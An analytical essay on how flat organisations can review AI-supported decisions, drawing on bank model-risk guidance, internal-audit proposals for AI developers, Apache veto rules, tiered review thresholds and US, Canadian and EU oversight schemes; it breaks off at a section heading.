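Banks use statistical models to decide how to lend and trade. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, described "effective challenge" of these models as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers need competence to find errors and influence to get others to act on them.

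On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes SR 11-7, the letter in which the Federal Reserve had issued the old guidance, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the OCC's version.

The Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge, which now requires appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. It omits two firmer passages from 2011. In the first, the agencies said that the people checking models should have explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings higher. In the second, they said that if a check found significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it resolved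 them, or should use it only under very tight constraints. A bank that departs from the 2026 guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone.

The guidance would also be little help with the supplier memo. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, announced a separate framework for those systems. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework, OCC (2026), has sixteen components, including internal audit and independent challenge, and suggests that riskier uses may need more independent validation. But the OCC wrote it for bank examiners, and the law firm Morrison Foerster points out that it does not establish supervisory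 expectations for banks (*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

A food cooperative isn't bound by any of this but can borrow whatever is useful. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This is encouraging for organisations without departments. Influence is harder to reproduce. In 2011 the agencies attributed it to explicit authority, stature within the organisation and support from higher management. A flat organisation has little or no higher management, so it has to put the reviewer's authority in writing if it wants a newer member to be able to review a founder's decision.

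The 2011 guidance also includes a practical test of a reviewer's influence, which is whether there are actual cases where a review changed a model or its use. The cooperative could count how many of the reviewer's objections led an owner to change a claim, a contract or a decision. If none of fifteen objections has led to a change after a year, the reviewer is probably raising poor objections or being ignored.

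### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett's article concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The argument can be set out as six premises and a conclusion:

1. The risks of frontier models are hard to assess, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and the methods for finding them are immature. Some of a developer's risk assessments will therefore be flawed.
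2. The people best placed to notice the flaws often have reasons not to. Developers often evaluate their own models, and a pause in development would be extremely costly to the people who have to decide whether the safety measures are good enough.
3. Some shortcomings will therefore go unnoticed unless someone deliberately looks for them.
4. The board is responsible for overseeing risk but depends on executives for its information.
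5. An internal audit team that is independent of senior management can look for shortcomings, tell the board about them, and give whistleblowers someone to approach.
6. Frontier developers did not appear to have such a team, judging by public information, although it is established practice in other industries.

Schuett concludes that AI companies should set up an internal audit team. The argument about incentives is the most persuasive part, because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. A researcher who has spent a year on a model may sincerely read an ambiguous test result as reassuring. The case for having internal auditors check such work is weaker, since outside evaluators might do some of the same checks. Schuett replies that internal auditors have other advantages, such as being able to handle a whistleblower's sensitive information without it leaving the company, and that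 companies should use both. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because members felt he had withheld information. Schuett uses the episode to show how much a gap between board and management can matter, but says it is hard to know what internal audit would have changed.

Schuett names three limits of internal audit. First, it slows work down, since busy people have to answer questions and some decisions take longer. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and might have added weeks or months. Second, senior managers can capture the audit team through informal influence, whatever the organisation chart shows. Third, the benefits depend on the individuals involved, because few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett judges that these limits do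 not outweigh the benefits, but doesn't measure either. This judgement is separate from the findings of studies of internal audit, most of which concern companies with boards and managers.

Much of the argument carries over to the cooperative. Its members also rely on analyses they cannot easily assess, and an owner who has worked for weeks on a supplier deal wants it to go through. The premise about the board needs the most adjustment, because in the cooperative the owner both has the information and makes the decision, while the colleagues affected by the result lack the information. The limits carry over too. Without senior managers, capture would come from a respected founder or from the reviewer's friends. Dependence on individuals is worse in a small group, where only one reviewer may be able to read a contract.

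### What survives in an organisation without an audit department

Gomez and colleagues start from Schuett's conclusion and ask how a company would carry it out. They consider what auditors should cover and see, who should employ them and how often they should work. They rate the options by reasoning from auditing standards and practice in other industries, not from the results of AI companies that have tried them.

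They divide the scope of audits into three levels. Model audits examine the model's capabilities and safeguards, but are expensive and quickly go out of date. System audits examine the surrounding systems, including access controls and monitoring. Governance audits examine who decides what, and are cheap and stable but can lose touch with what actually happens. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written policies when intruders exploited known weaknesses in its systems in 2017. The cooperative rents its AI model and cannot usefully audit it, but it can still check governance, because anyone can ask whether a high-impact decision had a named owner and a review. The reviewer should also trace some conclusions to their evidence, to check that practice matches policy.

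Their advice on access applies here almost unchanged. They divide the material into structural information (such as organisation charts), written procedures, operational evidence (such as interviews and incident records), and technical material (such as logs and the model itself). Without operational evidence, auditors can judge whether a rule is well designed but not whether people follow it. The cooperative's reviewer does not need the model's internals, but she does need to see the instructions and files the owner gave it and talk to the people who handle deliveries. If some records, such as payroll or medical notes, are too sensitive to open to her fully, the cooperative can give her temporary or partial access, and she should state what she couldn't see and limit her conclusion accordingly.

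An organisation can use an in-house review team, an outside provider, or a mixture in which an internal head of audit brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixture for AI developers. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later mixed internal and external auditors, and by 2024 did most of the work itself. An organisation of sixty people has no head of audit, but it can do something similar with a part-time reviewer from among its members and an occasional outsider for subjects that nobody inside understands. It should be wary of an outsider who also sells solutions to the problems they find, a conflict of interest that Gomez and colleagues warn of when auditors offer consultancy or software.

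Corporate audit schedules transfer least well to a small organisation. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and even a "rapid" review takes six to eight weeks, but the cooperative's owner has to answer a bidder within days. The cooperative should therefore start a review when somebody proposes a high-impact decision, though a yearly look back at the reviewer's own record is still worthwhile. Continuous automated auditing, another option for large companies, needs investment and skills that a small organisation is unlikely to have, and someone would have to check the automated system.

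### From comment to veto

A reviewer with a sound position can have very different amounts of power:

| Power | What the owner must do | When the owner can act | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Consider it | At once | The owner ignores it |
| Required written reply | Answer each objection in writing | After replying | The reply is "noted" |
| Hold | Answer the objection and wait | When the reviewer accepts the answer or the time runs out | The owner waits it out, or a deadline passes |
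| Veto | Change the proposal or persuade the reviewer | Only when the reviewer withdraws it | A mistaken reviewer blocks a good decision |

In the advice process, everyone consulted can comment. Requiring the decision's owner to reply in writing adds little work and puts some pressure on her, especially if the rules define what counts as a reply. "Noted" should not count. The owner could point to evidence, reword the claim, or write that she accepts the gap, for example "nobody has tested the shelf life, and I will order one month's supply first". Colleagues can then see what she knew when she signed.

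But a written reply produced five minutes before signing leaves no time for anyone to read it. A hold provides that time. The supplier contract shows how cheap this can be compared with a veto. If the claimed saving were real, a week's delay would cost the cooperative about €51. If the reviewer is right, the contract would cost €1,680 a year more than the present one, or €5,040 over three years. Let *p* be the chance that the reviewer is right, assume that the owner drops the contract when she is, and leave out the cost of her time. A hold is worth using if

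*p* × €5,040 > (1 − *p*) × €51

which is true for any *p* above 1%. A veto that ends the deal would lose the whole three-year saving of €7,920 if the reviewer is wrong:

*p* × €5,040 > (1 − *p*) × €7,920

A veto is worth using only if *p* is above 61%, so a reviewer can reasonably place a hold on a suspicion but needs to be fairly sure before using a veto. This difference disappears if the bidder withdraws the offer during the hold, so a hold should end before any real deadline. Even if owners ignored half of all correct objections, the threshold for a hold would still be only about 2%.

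The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit whose projects develop open-source software, lets qualified voters veto changes to a project's code. One negative vote stops a change until the voter withdraws it, and nobody can overrule it. To prevent capricious vetoes, the foundation requires a technical justification that shows why the change is bad, for example because it opens a security hole or slows the software down. A veto without a justification is invalid.

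The foundation restricts where the veto applies. A simple majority normally decides procedural questions. Members cannot veto the release of a finished software package, which needs at least three positive votes and more positive votes than negative. If someone finds a serious problem, the community usually cancels the vote, but in most cases the release manager has the final say. A plausible reason is that a programmer can amend and resubmit a blocked change, while a blocked release holds up everyone's work.

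A reviewer who blocks a decision must give a genuine reason, but doesn't have to persuade colleagues that it should prevail. The rules of one project on the Apache Software Foundation wiki require a valid reason for a veto and let others confirm whether a disputed veto is valid. Colleagues can therefore reject a veto based only on "I don't like it". If the reason is a security concern, they don't have to vote on whether it outweighs the benefits of the change.

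A flat organisation should adapt the rule before using it, because the rule puts the burden of proof on the objector, as consent decision-making does. Programmers can often meet that burden by running a test, but a reviewer would usually fail if she had to show that the supplier is unreliable. Her justification should instead name the claim, the evidence offered for it and what evidence is missing.

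Apache also allows "lazy consensus", in which somebody announces a plan and treats silence as agreement, often after three days. This suits small matters, but nobody can tell from silence whether anyone looked at the plan. The foundation doesn't allow it for code changes that projects must review before accepting. In those reviews, a positive vote strongly implies that the voter has personally tested the change. A reviewer who clears a decision should likewise write down what she checked, so that nobody mistakes a quick reading for a full trace.

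### A minimal role

The cooperative could set out the reviewer's role on one page. The numbers below are starting points for an organisation of about sixty people, and no study has tested this combination of rules.

The members' meeting or an elected committee appoints the reviewer and a deputy. Decision owners do not choose their reviewers. The deputy takes over when the reviewer has a stake in the decision or is about to be reviewed by its owner. Only the body that made the appointment can end it early, and it cannot do so while a hold is in force. Without these limits, a decision owner with many friends could have the reviewer removed.

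A reviewer serves for one year. She needs a few months to learn where the order records are and which suppliers have changed their names, but someone who holds the post indefinitely may come to depend on it or start to run things. The fixed end date also means she doesn't need to please anyone to be reappointed. Rotating the job without losing skill is a separate problem.

The reviewer has four protected hours a week, during which colleagues cover her ordinary work. If a careful trace takes six hours, she can review roughly two high-impact decisions a month, with some time left for answering questions and keeping records. If more decisions arrive, the cooperative has to add hours or leave some unreviewed. Schuett cites a study of internal audits of IT systems in which the factors behind good audits included enough time, quick answers from the people under review and a clearly defined scope.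 The cooperative can easily promise all of these and then let them slip when the warehouse is short-staffed.

The reviewer can open the source documents, the AI system's full output, and the instructions and files behind that output without going through the owner. She can also speak to anyone who knows about the decision.

A shared log records each objection, with the claim, the evidence offered, the gap, the owner's reply and, later, the outcome. Every member can read it unless it contains personal information. The log should include the reviewer's mistakes. Owners can fairly complain if she held ten decisions and was wrong about nine, but a few mistaken holds are acceptable when each costs €51.

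The reviewer can hold a decision once, for up to five working days, and must justify the hold when it begins. The owner answers in writing. If the reviewer then says nothing for two working days, the hold lapses, so that an absent reviewer cannot block a decision. The Apache project mentioned above is much slower to discount absent voters. When it cannot gather enough votes, somebody contacts them at least twice, at least seven days apart, before leaving them out of the count.

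If the two still disagree, three members with no part in the decision settle it before the five days are up. The cooperative can draw them by lot. They decide only whether the evidence supports the claim as worded. If it does, the hold ends. Otherwise, the owner has to withdraw or reword the claim and tell the people who relied on it before she decides, though she may still sign the contract. A twelve-person studio may not have three uninvolved members, so it could ask one person from another firm instead.

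These rules are not enough in two cases. The first is an emergency, such as a supplier suddenly going bankrupt. The 2026 bank guidance accepts that an urgent need may force a bank to use a model before it has been validated, and advises restricting the model's use and informing the people concerned about its limitations. The cooperative could likewise order two weeks' supply and leave the three-year contract for later. The second is a decision that could seriously injure people or take away their rights. It seems wrong for one owner to accept the gap on everybody's behalf in such a case, so the members' meeting, or another body the members have chosen, should have to agree. This requirement goes beyond assurance, and that body, not the reviewer, has the power to refuse.

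### Whether the role recreates hierarchy

A supporter of self-management might object that someone who can stop other people's decisions is a manager, whatever the organisation calls her. The advice process deliberately gives nobody the power to block a decision. Once a reviewer can delay a contract, owners will ask her in advance what she would accept. They may change a plan she dislikes because arguing would take a week. After a year she will know more about the organisation's important decisions than anyone else, and such knowledge gave the old managers much of their power.

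The reviewer's power covers the evidence, not the choice. She can hold a contract because the memo states that it "will save 11%" and the bids show otherwise, but not because she prefers the present supplier. If the owner rewrites the memo to state that the change costs 7% more but is still worth making because the new film is recyclable, the reviewer's objection about the saving no longer applies, as long as the evidence shows that the film is recyclable, though a manager could still refuse the change.

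Judging the evidence and making the choice are not fully separate. The reviewer decides which claims are important enough to check, and that depends partly on what she thinks the cooperative should care about. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, and members may reasonably disagree about that. If a hold lasts until an offer expires, it also makes the choice for everyone. The fixed time limit, the written justification and the panel reduce these problems but don't remove them. The Apache Software Foundation likewise observes that people who want to avoid conflict look for a substitute, such as a rule or somebody in charge, and that none of these replaces the hard work of resolving the conflict.

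Without a reviewer, though, the cooperative would still be subject to the informal influence of its founders and AI rankings. A reviewer's power at least has written limits and an end date. Members can check whether it is growing too large by reading the questions that owners send her. One warning sign is that owners ask "Would you be happy with this supplier?", as people used to ask their manager, instead of "Is this saving supported?"

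## How decisions are sorted into tiers of review

The cooperative's reviewer has four protected hours a week, enough to trace about two decisions a month. Her colleagues make many more AI-supported decisions than that, so they need to agree in advance which ones she reads and how closely. The usual solution is to sort decisions into tiers, each with its own depth of review.

### Why the same review for everything fails

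A fictional British software company has 200 staff and no managers. They make 400 AI-supported decisions a month, from choosing a hotel for a team meeting to pricing a new product. Three of them also spend ten hours a week each as reviewers, which gives the company 120 hours of review in a four-week month. Divided equally, that is 18 minutes per decision. This is more than the hotel choice needs, but for other decisions a reviewer might confirm that the cited sources exist and hardly have time to test an inference. A six-hour trace of every decision would take 2,400 hours, twenty times what the company has.

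Too much review also does harm. In Amazon's 2015 letter to shareholders, reprinted in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?*, Bezos writes that growing organisations tend to apply their heaviest decision process to matters that don't need it, which makes them slow and averse to risk and leads them to experiment less. He finds the opposite mistake less interesting, because companies that habitually make irreversible decisions lightly "go extinct before they get large". This is one executive's impression, not a measurement, but he is right to mention survivorship bias. Anyone who looks only at large, successful companies will see too much review more often than too little.

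### When a review pays for itself

The earlier comparison between a hold and a veto left out the reviewer's time. With that cost included, four quantities decide whether a review is worthwhile:

- *p* is the chance that the decision rests on an error serious enough to change it.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of such errors that a review finds.
- *L* is the loss the organisation avoids if it finds the error before acting.
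- *c* is the cost of the review.

A review prevents a loss only if there is an error and the reviewer finds it, which happens with probability *p* × *d*. The average saving is therefore *p* × *d* × *L*, and the organisation should review when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / (*p* × *d*)

Suppose 4% of the software company's decisions contain a serious error, a review finds half of these errors, and each review takes three hours of a reviewer's time, costing £150. The threshold is then £150 / (0.04 × 0.5), or £7,500. A hundred reviews would cost £15,000 and find two of the four errors expected, so each error found has to save at least £7,500 to cover the cost.

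The threshold's accuracy depends on the estimates used to calculate it. If reviewers find a quarter of the errors instead of half, it rises to £15,000. If the AI tool is worse than expected and 8% of decisions contain a serious error, it falls to £3,750. The company can estimate *p* by checking a random sample of past decisions, and *d* by planting known errors in work under review. The formula leaves out two opposing effects of review. Owners prepare more carefully when somebody may read their work, which makes review more valuable, but false alarms take up their time.

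*L* is easy to underestimate. The cooperative's supplier contract would have cost an extra €5,040 over three years. If *L* includes only that amount, then with the same figures in euros, a review would save about €101 on average and cost €150. But the memo's claim about shelf life was also unsupported. If the fruit in one delivery's worth of pouches spoiled, the cooperative would lose another €20,000 (10,000 packs at €2 each). Including that loss puts the contract well above the threshold.

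The same reasoning can set the boundaries between tiers of review. Suppose a one-hour review costs £50 and finds 30% of serious errors, while a six-hour trace costs £300 and finds 60% (these rates are invented). The short review is worthwhile above £50 / (0.04 × 0.3), or about £4,200. The trace costs £250 more and finds another 30% of errors, so it is worth the extra money only above £250 / (0.04 × 0.3), or about £20,800. The software company would then have three tiers. It would review only a random sample of decisions below £4,200, spend an hour on each decision from there up to £20,800, and trace the rest.

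### Five questions that stand in for the formula

Estimating *p* and *L* for 400 decisions a month is impractical, so owners can instead answer simpler questions whose answers each help estimate either *p* or *L*.

The first factor is the size of the harm, which is multiplied by the number of people affected. A wrong £40 deduction from one person's pay is a nuisance, but the same deduction from all 200 staff comes to £8,000, which is over the £7,500 threshold. Being able to reverse a decision limits how long the harm continues. Suppose the company overpays for a software subscription by £1,000 a month and somebody notices after two months. It loses £2,000 if it can cancel at any time, but £36,000 if it has signed for three years.

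The AI's influence and the novelty of the decision mostly affect *p*. An owner with evidence from outside the AI system may catch some of its errors before a reviewer sees the memo. If the owner catches half of them, *p* falls from 4% to 2% and the threshold doubles to £15,000. Novelty raises *p*. A company that has chosen fifty hotels knows roughly how often those choices go wrong, but it has no such record for its first contract in a foreign country. If it guesses 12% for that contract, the threshold falls to £2,500.

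A decision to dismiss someone, or one that might injure a customer or close the company, should go to the top tier regardless of the estimated loss. Averages are a poor guide to decisions that could close the company, because a closed company can't recover the loss through later decisions.

### Two rules from company practice

W. L. Gore & Associates, the American maker of Gore-Tex fabric, has a rule for that last kind of decision. It is named after a ship's waterline, because a hole below the waterline can sink the ship, while one above it is a nuisance. Gore's *Enterprise Culture* (2022) describes a company with leaders but few titles and no "bosses", where staff promise to consult the appropriate colleagues before any action that could seriously damage the company's long-term success or reputation. According to NASA (2013), anyone at Gore can make any decision relevant to their work if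 a bad outcome would not sink a division or the company.

Much of the waterline's appeal is that people can remember it without a checklist. But the rule requires consultation, not a check of the evidence, and an owner who trusts an AI summary may sincerely believe that nothing serious could go wrong. Short rules also tend to lose their specific requirements. Gore's website now explains "Waterline" as making "timely and informed decisions to drive enterprise success", without mentioning consultation.

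Amazon sorts decisions by how easily they can be reversed. In its shareholder letter for 2024, it describes a two-way door as a decision that people can make quickly and locally, and reverse with few or no consequences. A one-way door is difficult or impossible to reverse, so people decide more methodically. Amazon connects this rule with its wish for flatter organisations, in which the people doing the work own the two-way decisions, "which are the vast majority". In an earlier letter, it also advised against using the same process for every decision.

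The rule is easy to apply too broadly. Gupta (2017) presented it to readers of a business magazine under the heading "Any decision can be undone", although Bezos had claimed this only for most decisions. The rule is also harder to rely on when an AI system drafted the case for a decision, because people reverse a decision only if they find out it was a mistake. If a memo wrongly concludes that customers don't mind slower support, the company could reverse the change on any day, but it may lose customers for a year before anyone connects the losses to the change. Owners should therefore ask how soon they would notice an error as well as whether they could undo it.

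Neither company reports how often its staff misclassify decisions. The rules complement each other, since a decision can be easy to undo and still do great damage in a day. An organisation that wanted only two tiers could review every decision that is either below the waterline or a one-way door.

### Combining the AI's influence with the consequences

Neither rule takes account of how much an AI system contributed. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, published in October 2025, add that variable. They define influence as the weight of the AI's output compared with other evidence, such as expert judgement or operational data. Consequence covers the severity of the harm from a wrong decision, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before it does harm. They rate each as low, medium or high and combine the two in a matrix adapted from a 2018 engineering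 standard:

| Combined risk | Ratings that lead to it |
|---|---|
| High | Influence and consequence are both high |
| Medium-high | One is high and the other medium |
| Medium | Both are medium, or one is high and the other low |
| Low-medium | One is medium and the other low |
| Low | Both are low |

The level of risk determines the form of human oversight. At the highest level, a person keeps primary authority and the AI only supports the decision. At medium and medium-high risk, a person approves the output before anyone acts on it. At lower levels, the AI runs by itself while a person watches for anomalies.

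Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate their matrix with three cases. Bank loan approval rates high on both influence and consequences, so a loan officer makes the final decision. A system that predicts which students will struggle has high influence and medium consequences, so teachers check its predictions before acting. Appointment scheduling in a clinic has medium influence and low consequences, so staff step in only when something looks wrong. The two researchers chose these ratings themselves and did not test whether other people would rate the cases the same way or whether the matrix reduces errors. Their ratings may be inconsistent even within the paper. Before presenting the cases, they write that credit approval typically requires a person to approve the output, the middle form of oversight, but they assign the loan case the strictest form. They also include medium risk in the ranges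 for two different forms of oversight.

A more basic weakness of using the matrix to choose a depth of review is that it gives influence and consequence equal weight. Suppose one decision could lose £500 and follows the AI completely, while another could lose £500,000 and relies on the AI for a fifth of its reasoning. Both come out as "medium", but multiplying each loss by the AI's share gives £500 and £100,000. Losses vary by factors of a thousand and influence by a factor of perhaps five, so consequence should set the tier and influence should move it by one step at most.

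Owners are also likely to understate the AI's influence, because few people will write that they did what the machine suggested. "What evidence do you have that did not come through the AI?" is a better question than "How much did you rely on the AI?" In the cooperative's decision about its supplier, the owner had no such evidence.

### A month of 400 decisions

After sorting its decisions, the software company has a workload that its reviewers can just manage:

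| Tier | Decisions a month | Reviewed | Hours per review | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 340 | 17 (a random 5%) | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Top | 10 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 77 | | 118.5 |

The 1.5 spare hours are not enough to review another top-tier decision, and the company loses ten hours of reviewing time if one reviewer is ill for a week. Still, the ten most serious decisions get half of all reviewing time, compared with 2.5% under uniform review.

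If the middle tier doubles to 100 decisions, the workload rises to 168.5 hours. This could easily happen, because someone who used to write two proposals a month can produce ten with an AI system, but each one takes as long to read as before. If the reviewers protect the top tier and the random sample, each middle-tier decision gets 31 minutes instead of an hour. If they keep the middle tier at an hour, each top-tier decision gets 69 minutes instead of six hours. If they shorten neither, the queue grows by 48.5 hours a month, and after three months it contains more than a month's work. Holds with a fixed time limit would then start to lapse because nobody had read the owner's answer.

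Reviewers who are sent too many decisions will probably read each one a little faster without telling anyone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) describes this as oversight saturation. The report, which the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, is about AI agents, systems that act by themselves and may send people many requests for approval. Reviewers who face too many requests come to trust the system and stop forming their own view. Repeated approvals tire them until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skill to judge the work, all of which can happen long before a failure gets through.

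Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, per tier and per period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The advice also works well for a company where people make the decisions, except that the company would ask a colleague to wait instead of pausing an agent. Reid and colleagues don't give a number, so each organisation has to find its own limit. The signs to watch are the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each item, how often reviewers escalate or overrule, and how many planted errors they find. A reviewer who finishes one-hour reviews in twenty minutes without raising any objections has probably reached the limit.

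The company can use the threshold formula to choose among the remedies. It could raise the boundary between the low and middle tiers until the 50 smallest decisions drop out, which would bring the workload back to 119.75 hours. If those decisions have about £5,000 each at stake, expected losses would rise by about £3,000 a month (50 × 0.04 × 0.3 × £5,000). Fifty more hours of review would cost £2,500, so adding hours is slightly better if the company can find people who know enough to do the work. If it raises the boundary instead, it should record that as a decision to accept more risk. Otherwise members will remember only that those 50 decisions were "low-tier".

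### Official schemes

Governments have written more detailed rules than companies, but these mostly classify AI systems or their uses rather than individual decisions. Classifying the whole system makes sense when it decides thousands of benefit claims in the same way. In the software company, one chatbot helps choose both the hotel and a product's price, so the company can't give the chatbot a single tier.

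Canada has the most finely graded scheme. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete an impact assessment and publish the result before it puts an automated decision system into production. The government amended the directive in June 2025 after a fourth review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The assessment itself, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may take 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level:

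| Level | Impact | Score | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | None required |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert |
| III | High | 51–75% | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, two independent reports |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out the requirements for reviewers. Reviewers first check the department's answers in the assessment to confirm the impact level. If the assessment needs updating, they stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. A review may take one to three months, and the department must publish it, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production.

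The step most worth copying is having the reviewer check the tier first, since a wrong level would make every later step wrong too. The scoring is less suitable for a small organisation. A system with a risk score of 28% is at level II, but the deduction for good mitigation lowers the score to 23.8%, which is level I, so nobody outside the project has to check whether the mitigation is as good as the department reports. Adding up points also lets low scores elsewhere offset serious answers. A system with the maximum score for its decision and its impact, but no other points, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%, and be at level II. Real systems with severe effects will usually collect points elsewhere too, but one very serious answer ought to be enough for the top tier.

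The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. For a question about risk, this means that an unknown risk is scored as a low one. An owner in the software company who doesn't know how many customers a price change affects should instead choose the higher tier until somebody finds out.

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into legal classes, and its high-risk class covers AI in certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 14 requires human oversight aimed at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as Kandikatla and Radeljić note. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties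 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk in some circumstances, such as when it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document that assessment. A flat organisation that uses AI to choose whom to hire may therefore have legal duties under the Act, whatever tier its own rules assign to the decision.

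American federal agencies sort uses of AI into only two classes, high-impact and not high-impact. They follow memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain listed purposes are high-impact, such as patient diagnosis and traffic control. An official who thinks that a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who may revisit the classification at any time.

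High-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators, human oversight, a route of appeal and a way for users to give feedback. The impact assessment must include the findings of an independent reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the system. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs. The reviewer can comment but cannot put the use on hold or require a reply. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compares the memorandum with its predecessor, which assigned this review to the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board. Agencies now have more freedom to choose the reviewer, and she expects them to use it unevenly because some have far more staff and expertise than others.

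Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the requirements if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. The officer may also issue a written waiver of a requirement for a particular use if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB gave agencies 365 days to meet the requirements and told them to stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

### What happened at the American deadline

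The year ended on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* draws on questions to 28 agencies and their published inventories of AI uses. The Department of Labor reported that it had implemented every required practice. It listed a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help to review colonoscopies. It retired four others or returned them to a pre-deployment stage.

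NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and that staff were still developing the monitoring. OMB's rules count independent review as a safeguard, so the two statements conflict. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory.

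The Department of Energy reclassified two other uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system, while its one deployed use that remained high-impact had not yet met every requirement. Energy also had one of the few waivers in use. The department's Chief AI Officer had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The inventory lists the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. Either the classification or the waiver appears to be out of date.

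None of the compliance plans covered in FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) confirmed an approved waiver. Agencies chose different ways to classify their AI uses. The Department of Energy had a working group that wrote a checklist, Labor had a form, and Transportation had a review committee.

These reports are good evidence of what agencies entered in their inventories, but not of how careful the reviews were or whether an independent reviewer found anything that changed a system. Reclassifying a tool may change only the paperwork, whereas retiring it or returning it to testing changes what the agency does.

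### Telling correction from avoidance

Moving a use to a lower tier can be correct. Copilot is a general office assistant, and someone may have labelled it high-impact out of caution when staff only used it to draft emails. If the laboratory also used it to shortlist job applicants, the new label would be wrong. FedScoop gives no reasons for the change because the Department of Energy did not reply. The Environmental Protection Agency described only a general effort to confirm the status of its uses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which reclassifications were corrections.

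The written reason for placing a decision in a lower tier is the best evidence of whether it belongs there. The reason should refer to the definition of "high-impact" and to a fact that somebody else can check, such as "we stopped ranking applications with this tool in February". Running out of time to finish the review is a reason to ask for a waiver or stop using the tool, but it has no bearing on how much harm the tool could do. Having a person check every output is not a sufficient reason either, because OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

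An honest re-examination of fifty classifications will usually find a few that are too low as well as some that are too high, so a batch containing only downgrades should be checked. It is more suspicious if most of the downgraded uses have unfinished requirements. Timing alone is weaker evidence, because a deadline also prompts people to read the definition properly for the first time. The three American reclassifications are too few to show any pattern.

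The software company can easily make such patterns visible by logging every change of tier with the date, the reason, the person who made it and any review due at the time. If owners moved thirty decisions to a lower tier in a year, and twenty-five of those were due for review within days, the members should ask why.

### Who assigns the tier

The decision owner knows the most about the decision but also has the strongest reason to choose a low tier, because lower tiers mean less waiting. Higher tiers give reviewers more influence, but lower tiers reduce their workload when they are overloaded. An official who promotes AI also has a conflict of interest. OMB wants each Chief AI Officer to promote the agency's AI goals, and it gives the same person the power to grant waivers and make the final decision on classification.

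Anyone who might assign the tier has some bias, so it seems best to divide the job. The members' meeting sets the boundaries between tiers once a year, when no particular decision is at stake. The owner answers the five questions and proposes a tier, and any colleague with a reason can ask for a higher one. A reviewer may raise the tier alone but may lower it only with a written reason and the agreement of a second person who has no part in the decision. Lowering should be harder because a tier wrongly lowered can lead to the full loss that review is meant to prevent, while one wrongly raised wastes a few hours. An owner who thinks a reviewer raises tiers too readily can take the dispute to the three-member panel that settles disputes over holds.

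### Splitting a decision

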